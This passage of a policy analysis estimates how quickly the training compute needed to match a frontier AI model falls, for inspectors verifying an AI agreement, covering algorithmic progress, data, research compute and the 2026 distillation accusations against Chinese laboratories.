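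The critic's more basic complaint was that the slopes vary too much. They run from 2x to 30,000x a year, and some exceeded a billion x when Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, such as Grok 4. The critic argued that a method with such different results at neighbouring levels is measuring something besides progress. Scher replied that the spread is a reason to distrust any particular number, but not to go back to 3x, since 11 of his 12 levels were above 3x and nine were above 10x. His overall estimate for the coming year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. By the end the critic agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress.

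Benchmark tuning is harder to correct for. Newer models may be tuned more heavily to the tests in the index, and test questions leak into training data over time, so the index may overrate recent low-compute models. Scher acknowledged this but had no correction for it. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho guesses that the effect on the estimates is modest because some of the models' gains carry over to other tasks, but he can't quantify it.

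Reasoning models can make up for less training by using more compute when they run. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B. Scher counts this substitution as progress and points out that running costs are small for anyone planning serious harm. In one study, language models produced working cyber exploits for about $24 each. His critic thought running costs do matter for the hardest tasks that models can currently do.

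Scher's view fits the inspectors' problem better here, because a model that needs a tenth of the compute to train is harder to detect during training, even if it needs more compute to run. A state that wanted to run thousands of copies would still have to find chips for them, but it could do that after it had the weights.

### The forecast for September 2026

Scher and his critic both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 points with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Each predicted the least training compute a model would need to score 65 a year later, by 29 September 2026.

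| Forecaster | Predicted compute (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20x |
| Critic | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | about 13x |

They disagreed much less than it had seemed from their argument. But the critic added that a target like this tends to overstate real catch-up progress, for the reasons already given.

The date has passed, but neither forecast can be scored as written, because Artificial Analysis now uses a new edition of its index. Even the stronger Kimi K3 scored only 57 on that edition. To score the forecasts, someone would have to run the most efficient models of 2026 on the December 2025 edition and estimate their training compute.

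Epoch's index doesn't settle the matter either. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both from 2026, took far more compute than either forecast, but both scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, and their developers weren't trying to match its score with as little compute as possible. To check their own forecasts, inspectors should run each new low-compute model on a fixed set of tests.

### Prices, and estimates from 2026

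*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also estimates about 3x a year, but uses a different method, based on the cost of running a model through a benchmark. It fits a regression of price on score and date, using prices from April 2024 to the autumn of 2025 and only models that beat earlier ones on price or score. At a fixed score, the price fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7x a year on a mathematics test.

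Prices also fall because companies compete and chips improve. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with only open-weight models, which any company can host, so none can charge much above cost. They then divided the yearly price decline by the yearly improvement in hardware performance per dollar. The remaining decline was 3.2x a year on the science questions (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x) and 3.3x on mathematics (1.4x to 7.9x).

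This rate is for running models, and the rate for training them can change separately. A developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a smaller one for longer, which uses more training compute. According to an estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a tenfold reduction takes 10 to 100 times as much additional training compute. The price figures also vary widely with capability. For models of all kinds, the price fell 31x a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7x a year in the lowest. An agreement on advanced AI would mostly concern the highest band.

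None of the sources that give figures near 3x measures the compute needed to train a system that matches an existing one, so their agreement can make the figure look better supported than it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 2024 estimate and the price study alongside a guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The 2024 estimate describes how well models predict text after the first stage of training, and the price study describes the cost of running them.

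Work from 2026 has added few new measurements of that quantity. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts algorithmic progress at only about 1.6x a year, but with the amount of data and the model size held fixed. A hidden project could change both, and better data may be responsible for much of the total gain. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that, for models without reasoning training, the compute needed for modest capability fell by up to 8,000x over its whole sample period. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, shows no new estimate of the rate after Ho's February 2026 essay.

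In that essay Ho reviewed most of these studies and gave his own best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Unlike the 2024 figure, his is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. One of his reasons is that quite different methods all indicate rapid progress. He also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That comparison suggests a rate between 2x and 5x a year, well below 10x, and Ho admits that his guess might change from one day to the next.

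### A range for inspectors

| Source | What falls | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for a fixed loss, first stage of training only | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95%); 1.5x–64x on updated data |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute for a fixed time horizon | 3.5x | 2x–37x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, leading models | Compute for a fixed capability | 6x | 1x–50x across model families |
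| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most efficient models | Compute for a fixed capability | 9x | 3x–40x across model families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, lines | Compute for a fixed capability | 10x (median) | 2x–400x across levels |
| Scher, in MIRI's post | Compute for a fixed index score | 16x (median), 57x (weighted mean) | 2x–30,000x across levels |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running open-weight models | 3.2x–3.3x | 1.4x–7.9x (90%) |
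| Ho's judgement, Epoch AI | All training compute | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |
| Scher's judgement, in MIRI's post | Training compute for matching an existing model | 20x | 2x–200x (80%) |

The table's rows measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The lower figures mostly leave out savings that a hidden project could make, while the highest include a saving that inspectors may already have counted. Inspectors who start from the least compute known to have matched Grok 4 have already accounted for the hundredfold difference between Grok 4 and its most efficient rivals. Applying 57x a year to that starting point would count part of the difference twice, because the 57x figure comes partly from trend lines that start at inefficient models.

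A reasonable central rate is therefore 10x a year. It is Ho's best guess and the median of his 2025 lines, and close to the 9x for the most efficient models. For the slow case, 3x is better than the 2x at the bottom of Ho's interval, because most of the studies behind the low figures miss post-training gains. For the fast case, inspectors can use 50x over a single year.

The fast case needs a lower annual rate over longer periods. At 50x a year, the required compute would fall 125,000-fold in three years, but in 2024 Ho and colleagues could not find a fall of even 10,000-fold in more than a decade of data. At 20x a year, it would fall 8,000-fold in three years, the same as the largest fall in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. A rate of 20x is therefore already a severe assumption for an agreement meant to last several years.

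| Time since the starting model's release | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Three years | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |

These figures are the FLOP needed to match Grok 4, starting from DeepSeek-V3.2's 4.2 × 10²⁴. They cover only the final training run. The decline is counted from December 2025, when DeepSeek-V3.2 came out, rather than from the day inspectors make the calculation. At the central rate, the required compute had already fallen nearly sevenfold by October 2026, ten months later.

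Which case to use depends on the decision. *From AGI to ASI* mentions an estimate of 6x a year but uses 3x to keep its forecast of AI progress conservative. For inspectors, a conservative assumption is a high rate, because they most need to avoid looking for a facility larger than the one a rival needs. They should plan their searches around the fast case and use the central case to judge how long an agreement is likely to stay verifiable. Negotiators can use the slow case to test a proposed agreement. If the agreement would fail even at 3x a year, better estimates of the rate are unlikely to save it.

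If inspectors know only how much compute the declared model used, they should first estimate from the training records how much was wasted, then apply the same annual rates to the rest.

Inspectors can best limit the error from a wrong rate by relying on it for as short a time as possible. Each time they revise the starting figure to reflect a newer, more efficient model, they can extrapolate from that figure instead of the old one. If they can do this every six months, they only have to extrapolate over about a sevenfold fall, even at a rate of 50x a year.

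## Checking whether a small secret project would get the same gains

The central rate of 10x a year comes from an industry in which developers read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and download each other's models. A hidden project would have fewer chips and fewer people, and it couldn't openly ask anyone for help. If its methods improved more slowly than the industry's, inspectors would have more time than they would at 10x a year.

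A small secret project could get smaller gains for three reasons. Some new methods save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The best methods and data may belong to a few companies that don't share them. Finding new methods also takes compute, which a project hiding its chips may not be able to spare.

### Methods that gain with size

A scale-dependent improvement is a change in method whose efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run. Most of the evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which compared old and new designs trained from scratch. The old design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which researchers commonly used for language before 2017. The new one was the transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models. The experiments were tiny,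 with models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and training runs of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP. The final set of runs took three days on eight older Nvidia chips.

In the first version of the paper, the LSTM needed 6.3x as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss when the transformer used 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26x as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. A revised version gives 7.9x and 29x at about the same sizes. For both designs, the loss L falls towards a floor of 1.9 as training compute C grows:

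L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

A is a constant for each design. The exponent α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer gains more from each increase in compute. To match the loss of a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in its compute.

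Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose benefit depends on scale. Until 2022, many developers followed a rule from OpenAI researchers that put most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. The Chinchilla study then showed that model and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount of compute they use to represent a notable 2023 model. The other changes they tested gave a total gain of less than 10x, and those made since 2017 helped about as much in larger runs as in smaller ones.

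In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 10²³ FLOP and found a total gain of more than 20,000x over the LSTM. In the revised version, they find a gain of 3,360x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the two scale-dependent changes. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought a gain of only 20x, less than the 32x from better chips. They infer that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets much more than those with small budgets.

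Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version's figures to show how this affects the annual rate. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400x, or about 3.3x a year, with training runs growing as they actually did. It would have risen only 155x, or about 1.9x a year, if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155x came from the switch to transformers, which can happen only once.

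Anson Ho, whose guess of 10x a year is the central rate used here, thinks scale dependence is real but doubts the size of the effect. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he objects that the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP while the conclusion is about 10²³. The degree of scale dependence could itself change over those five orders of magnitude. According to the revised paper, if the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total of 3,360x could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. Gundlach and colleagues also say that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTM at larger sizes.

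Some evidence suggests the effect is larger than they found. They count mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a fixed 2x gain. Forethought cites two other studies, one that found a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP and one that found 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both found that the gain grows with compute. The gain from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, since a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before it can learn from being rewarded, but nobody has measured this well.

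### Whether a hidden run counts as small

A run of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP is small next to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶, but a hidden run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's, at 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would still get almost all the benefit of transformers and Chinchilla's correction. That is about 300 times the 2023 reference size and four million times the largest of the experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model whose developer had limited access to advanced chips. It took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 31 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Josephson argues that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours was evidently enough scale for them.

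However, the run gets smaller each year, so scale dependence could eventually slow the decline. That would probably happen too late to help inspectors. A single H100 at 40% of its rated speed does about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so by the time a matching run has shrunk to the 2023 reference size, one chip could do it, and inspectors couldn't count on finding a single chip.

Scale dependence gives more protection when the declared model is at the frontier. Suppose a developer trains it with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and discovers something that scales as well as the transformer did. The efficiency gain would shrink by 2.4x for each tenfold drop in compute, so a rival with a hundredth of the compute would get only about a sixth of it. The leading model would then pull further ahead than the usual rates suggest. But Gundlach and colleagues found only two scale-dependent changes between 2012 and 2023, and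 the second had a modest benefit, so inspectors shouldn't plan on another.

The finding also weakens some estimates of the annual rate more than others. The 2024 estimate of about 3x a year came from models that grew over time. In a thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes supposes that everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their runs. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as the runs grew, a study of this kind would report tenfold algorithmic progress after 2018, although the algorithms hadn't changed.

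The trend lines through the models that reached a fixed capability with the least compute don't have this problem, because growth in training runs can't make a later model reach the same level with less compute. Those lines have other faults, but they are closer to what a verifier needs, and their median was 10x. Scale dependence is therefore a weak reason to lower the rate for a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

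### Who has the efficient methods

Differences between developers matter more. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Its regression splits each score into four parts:

log-odds of a correct answer = β log C + period + developer + model.

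C is training compute. The period term covers progress that all developers share, the developer term covers whatever one company consistently does better, and the model term covers the rest. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so any other term that adds 0.79 counts as a tenfold efficiency gain.

Shared progress raised compute efficiency 7.5x between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5x a year. The gaps between companies were much larger. Compared with the average small developer, DeepSeek got 2.3x as much from its compute and Microsoft about 61x. Even within one company, after adjusting for release dates, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41x as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

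Microsoft's 61x advantage probably comes in large part from its Phi series, small models trained largely on synthetic data. A company can tailor such data to the kind of question in the exam, so the advantage may be smaller on other work. Still, the figure suggests that the starting point of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is based on Chinese models like DeepSeek's, may be too high.

Every large developer in the study was more efficient than the average small one. But an inspector can't assume that a small secret project would also be less efficient, because most small developers are unlike a state's secret project. They include nonprofits and companies with little data of their own, whereas a state could staff a hidden project with people from its best laboratory and give them that laboratory's code and data. The project would then be as efficient as the laboratory, even if it had few chips.

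The study's largest fall in required compute, nearly 8,000x, also depends on small developers. Among large developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score (15%, after correcting for guessing) fell 50x, from about 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. The 8,000x figure implies that a small developer reached the same score with only about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in half a day. But the small developer may have used the outputs of larger models, and the study doesn't count the compute that went into those, so the 50x figure is the safer guide to what better methods achieved.

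### How much comes from better data

Whether a secret project can keep up also depends on where the gains come from. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress is really improvement in training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but perform far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 saw large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience rather than detailed evidence, and he proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

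Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this experiment. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by 12x and the newest recipe reduced it by 3.7x. Using both reduced it by about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year, which is well below the 44x from multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when they combined several changes to the design.

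Byrnes reaches a similar view by a different method. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have saved less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 for $73, whereas the original cost about $43,000. He suggests the 600x saving might consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from using the chips better and 8x from data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP required, so on his split the requirement fell 40x in seven years, or 1.7x a year. He stresses that he isn't an expert and hasn't checked the split in detail.

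These rates are far below 10x, but they were measured on very small models and exclude most of what a hidden project would use. Patel and Han tested neither synthetic data nor post-training, so their results exclude the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning methods, and nearly all their datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

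The importance of data mostly makes inspectors' work harder, because data is easy to copy. Patel and Han's 12x gain came from datasets that anyone can download. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large models have enough capacity to learn from poor material too. If so, gains from data would favour a small hidden run, the reverse of what Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

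Private data is harder for an outsider to get. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. Developers also pay for simulated websites and computer systems in which models practise tasks. A secret project without a leading laboratory behind it would have to buy this material, make it or do without.

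### The compute needed to find new methods

A hidden project starts with everything its builders already know. To improve further, it needs new methods, which researchers have to test on chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute this takes. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. He found that researchers could still have developed about half of them if their total operations had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or if their hardware had been capped at eight H100s.

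| Innovation | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) | Within GPT-2's compute | Within eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| AdamW, a training procedure | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do the same calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| PTD-P, a way to split training across many chips | Negligible | 479 | Yes | No |
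| FP8-LM, training with less precise numbers | 1.1 × 10²³ | 16 | No | No |
| Chinchilla's correction | 1.1 × 10²³ | Not known | No | Not known |
| DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 1.6 × 10²³ | Not known | No | Not known |
| Multi-token prediction | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not known | No | Not known |

Researchers could have developed the transformer, the most valuable scale-dependent improvement on record, within both caps, because its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips from 2016. Finding Chinchilla's correction would have exceeded the cap on operations, because researchers had to train many models of different sizes.

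These caps are far tighter than any limit a hidden project would face. The experiments for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of DeepSeek-V3.2's final run. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s could repeat them in nine days. The original research took more compute than this, because Barnett could count only published experiments, which leave out failed attempts and many of the later tests that showed an idea still worked at full size. He also notes that researchers short of compute would use it more carefully.

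Research is taking more compute, though. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5x a year. Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s per innovation by 2028. In the central case, matching Grok 4 at the end of 2028 would take only 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so developing one typical innovation would take more than 200 times as much compute as the training run. A project with just enough chips for the final run could not do that research and would depend on methods from elsewhere.

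Researchers disagree about how far small experiments can replace large ones. In tests on a model of 165 million parameters, Josephson and his colleagues got a combined gain of 3.5x from three methods that work at any size. He compares this with gains of 10x to 50x from methods that need large runs and can look useless in small tests. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is small only by their standards. A hidden cluster of several thousand chips could also run experiments of that size, but one with a few dozen would struggle.

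### Published methods and leaks

A hidden project could rely on other people's research for most of what it needs. Barnett lists 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek developed. The other 12 came from elsewhere, and DeepSeek could read about them in published papers. This openness weakens the case that isolation would hold a project back, since its staff can read papers and download models without revealing anything.

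Leaks could supply some of what companies don't publish. The most valuable secret may be which of many promising ideas still worked at full scale, because a project with little compute could then avoid repeating the failed experiments.

Secrecy would still cause delays. If new methods reach the project six months late and the industry's algorithmic efficiency improves 10x a year, the project needs about 3.2x as much compute as an up-to-date developer at any given time. Its compute requirement still falls at the same rate. It would fall more slowly only if some methods never arrived, for example because leading companies stopped publishing or an agreement restricted research.

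### AI systems as researchers

Automated research could make up for a shortage of staff. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, a developer could run far more of them than there are leading human researchers today, and that software might then improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The assumption of a fixed stock would fit a hidden project unusually well, because such a project can't easily add chips. It would also need fewer people who might reveal the project.

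The same analysis names two obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new model may take months to train. It expects better algorithms to ease both by reducing the compute that experiments and training runs need. Ho is more doubtful. He argues that if much past progress came from larger training runs, earlier studies have overestimated the contribution of research effort, and extra researchers on the same chips would achieve less than those studies predict. He leans towards thinking that limited compute will prevent a runaway acceleration, but he doesn't rule one out. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, and in a hidden cluster they would compete with the experiments for those chips.

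Data may be an exception. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that past improvements in datasets look like work an automated researcher could do by repeatedly changing the data, training a model and checking whether it improves. One H100 could do three such training runs a day at the scale of Patel and Han's experiments, which used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Most evidence on automation so far concerns engineering. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Writing code faster helps any project, but this finding doesn't show that AI systems can discover new training methods with little compute. Inspectors have reason to plan for the fast case, but no measurement yet justifies making it their central case.

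### Matching the rate to the party

The right rate depends on who is running the hidden project. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to reducing the compute needed to reach modest scores. If the same split holds for a total gain of 10x a year, a project that gets only the shared half would improve by √10, or about 3.2x a year. That is close to the 3.5x measured for shared progress and to the slow case of 3x. The split comes from models without reasoning training, so it is only a rough guide.

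A party with a leading laboratory should get the central rate of 10x. Its researchers can keep working openly on the declared model, and whatever they learn will also help the hidden one. For a party without such a laboratory, 3x is a fair central estimate, along with the higher starting figure for a project that has to develop its own recipe. Inspectors should still plan searches around the fast case for both, because they can't know what has leaked.

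The declared model's training records can help show whether a party has an efficient training recipe. If the model reached its level of capability with close to the least compute known, the party clearly has one. A wasteful declared model is much weaker evidence that the party lacks one, because efficiency can vary 41x within a single company, so the same laboratory may have a far better recipe that it didn't use.

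## Adjusting for training on the declared model's outputs

A project that lacks the declared model's training methods may still be able to use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes distillation as a computationally efficient way to move capabilities from a large model to a smaller one with little loss of performance. Most of the saving seems to fall outside the large training run that inspectors look for, and their starting figure of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match Grok 4 probably includes much of it already. If distillation were that efficient at every stage of training, a hidden project could match Grok 4 with far less compute than the starting figure.

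### Learning from probabilities and from text

In ordinary training, a model's loss at each position in a passage is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The passage doesn't show which other tokens would have been reasonable.

In the technical form of distillation, which researchers described in 2015, the student sees the probability that the teacher gave to every possible token. Its loss at each position becomes

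−Σ p(a) log q(a),

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. After the words "the patient's temperature was", a teacher might give 50% to "normal", 30% to "high" and almost nothing to "purple". The student learns all of that from one position, whereas a page of ordinary text would have shown it a single word. It can therefore learn more from each token, and may need fewer of them.

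Most of what people now call distillation is simpler. A developer sends questions to the teacher, saves the written answers and trains the student on them as if they were ordinary text. Developers do this because companies that sell access to a model through an API, an interface for other people's software, don't expose the probabilities that the technical method needs. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, gives this explanation in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He prefers to call the text version synthetic data.

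Training on the declared model's probabilities reduces the number of tokens a student needs, including in the first stage of training, which has usually taken most of the compute. Training on its text mainly saves the work of producing good material for post-training, such as worked solutions and well-written code. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) suggests that Chinese laboratories could get comparable data from experts at home, but prefer to distil because models are far cheaper than people and give much of the same quality.

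Using the teacher's probabilities generally requires its weights. The owner of the declared model has them, and anyone can download them if the model is open-weight. A rival without the weights has to train on the text the teacher generates.

The best-known early case of distillation is DistilBERT, from 2019, which took about 3% of the training compute of BERT, the Google language model it imitated. This figure is a poor guide to a hidden project today because BERT was tiny by current standards and had no reinforcement learning stage, and because the figure excludes the compute Google used for BERT itself.

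### When a student beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when learning from a teacher's probabilities beats ordinary training. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. In some experiments they held the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and the amount of text. In others they held the student fixed and varied the teacher. They then fitted an equation for the student's loss. In simplified form, it is

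L_S = L_T + k × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor k depends on how strong the teacher is relative to the student, and the other letters are constants. As the student grows and trains on more text, its loss approaches the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so size doesn't appear in the equation. The equation fitted their results to within about 1%.

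Researchers have also observed a "capacity gap". A stronger teacher model improves the student up to a point, but beyond that point the student gets worse because it can no longer imitate the teacher's outputs. A project training a small student therefore can't assume that a stronger declared model would be a better teacher, and might get better results from a weaker one.

Ordinary training always caught up with distillation when given enough compute. Below that point, distillation produced a better student than ordinary training did with the same compute, provided a teacher already existed. The point rises with the student's size, so distillation helps large students over a wider range of compute than small ones. A student with tens of billions of parameters might well be in the range where distillation helps, but that is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

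The comparison also depends on whose compute counts. With the usual approximations, the total cost of distillation is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T,

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The terms are the cost of training the student, of running the teacher over the student's text, and of training the teacher in the first place. When Busbridge and colleagues included the teacher's training and distilled it into only one student, ordinary training always gave a better result. A project with no teacher available therefore has no reason to train one in secret for a single student.

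A project that uses the declared model as its teacher doesn't need compute to train that model, which was already trained in a data centre that inspectors know about. It may still need compute to run the teacher. Suppose the student has 50 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token) and the teacher has 150 billion. Training the student then takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and running the teacher takes another 3 × 10¹¹, so distillation saves compute only if it more than halves the number of tokens needed. If the teacher runs in a declared data centre instead, the hidden cluster only needs enough compute to train the student.

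These results describe how well models predict web text after the first stage of training. They don't cover reasoning, coding or other abilities that developers add in post-training. Experience with larger models is mixed. Busbridge and colleagues cite gains in several model families, including Google's Gemma and Gemini, but also a 2024 study in which distillation produced weaker models than ordinary training.

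### Reaching the teacher's level

In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Busbridge and colleagues' equation partly supports this, since the student's loss approaches the teacher's as the student improves. But a student can surpass its teacher, as happened in some of their experiments. Lambert also recalls a time when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of its larger sibling Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic distilling Sonnet from versions of Opus.

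Even if a distilled model could never surpass its teacher, that limit would do little to reassure a verifier, because a hidden system only has to match the declared model. The limit would matter more under an agreement that lets declared models keep improving, because a project that relied on distillation would have to wait for each new teacher, collect its outputs and train again.

### The accusations of 2026

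Much of the public evidence about distillation between rivals consists of accusations by American companies and agencies against Chinese laboratories. The Chinese government rejects these accusations.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleged that three laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, and such grades can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

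Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with high confidence, partly from account data that matched particular employees. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the resulting model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is right, a distiller can start collecting outputs from a new teacher model almost at once, and most of its delay comes from its own training.

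In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. ThePrint reported that Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba.

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

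The advisory's timeline is inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but not within the stated period. This inconsistency doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which outputs went into which model.

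The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled data. That is a fair objection to the cost figure, but it doesn't change the estimate of the final run's compute.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards because American developers distil Chinese models too. For example, Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* notes that Thinking Machines, an American company, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model.

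The American side objects to access without permission, not to distillation as such. The Institute for Law & AI quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, calling the legitimate use of distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The dispute is also about how much the Chinese companies have gained from unauthorized access.

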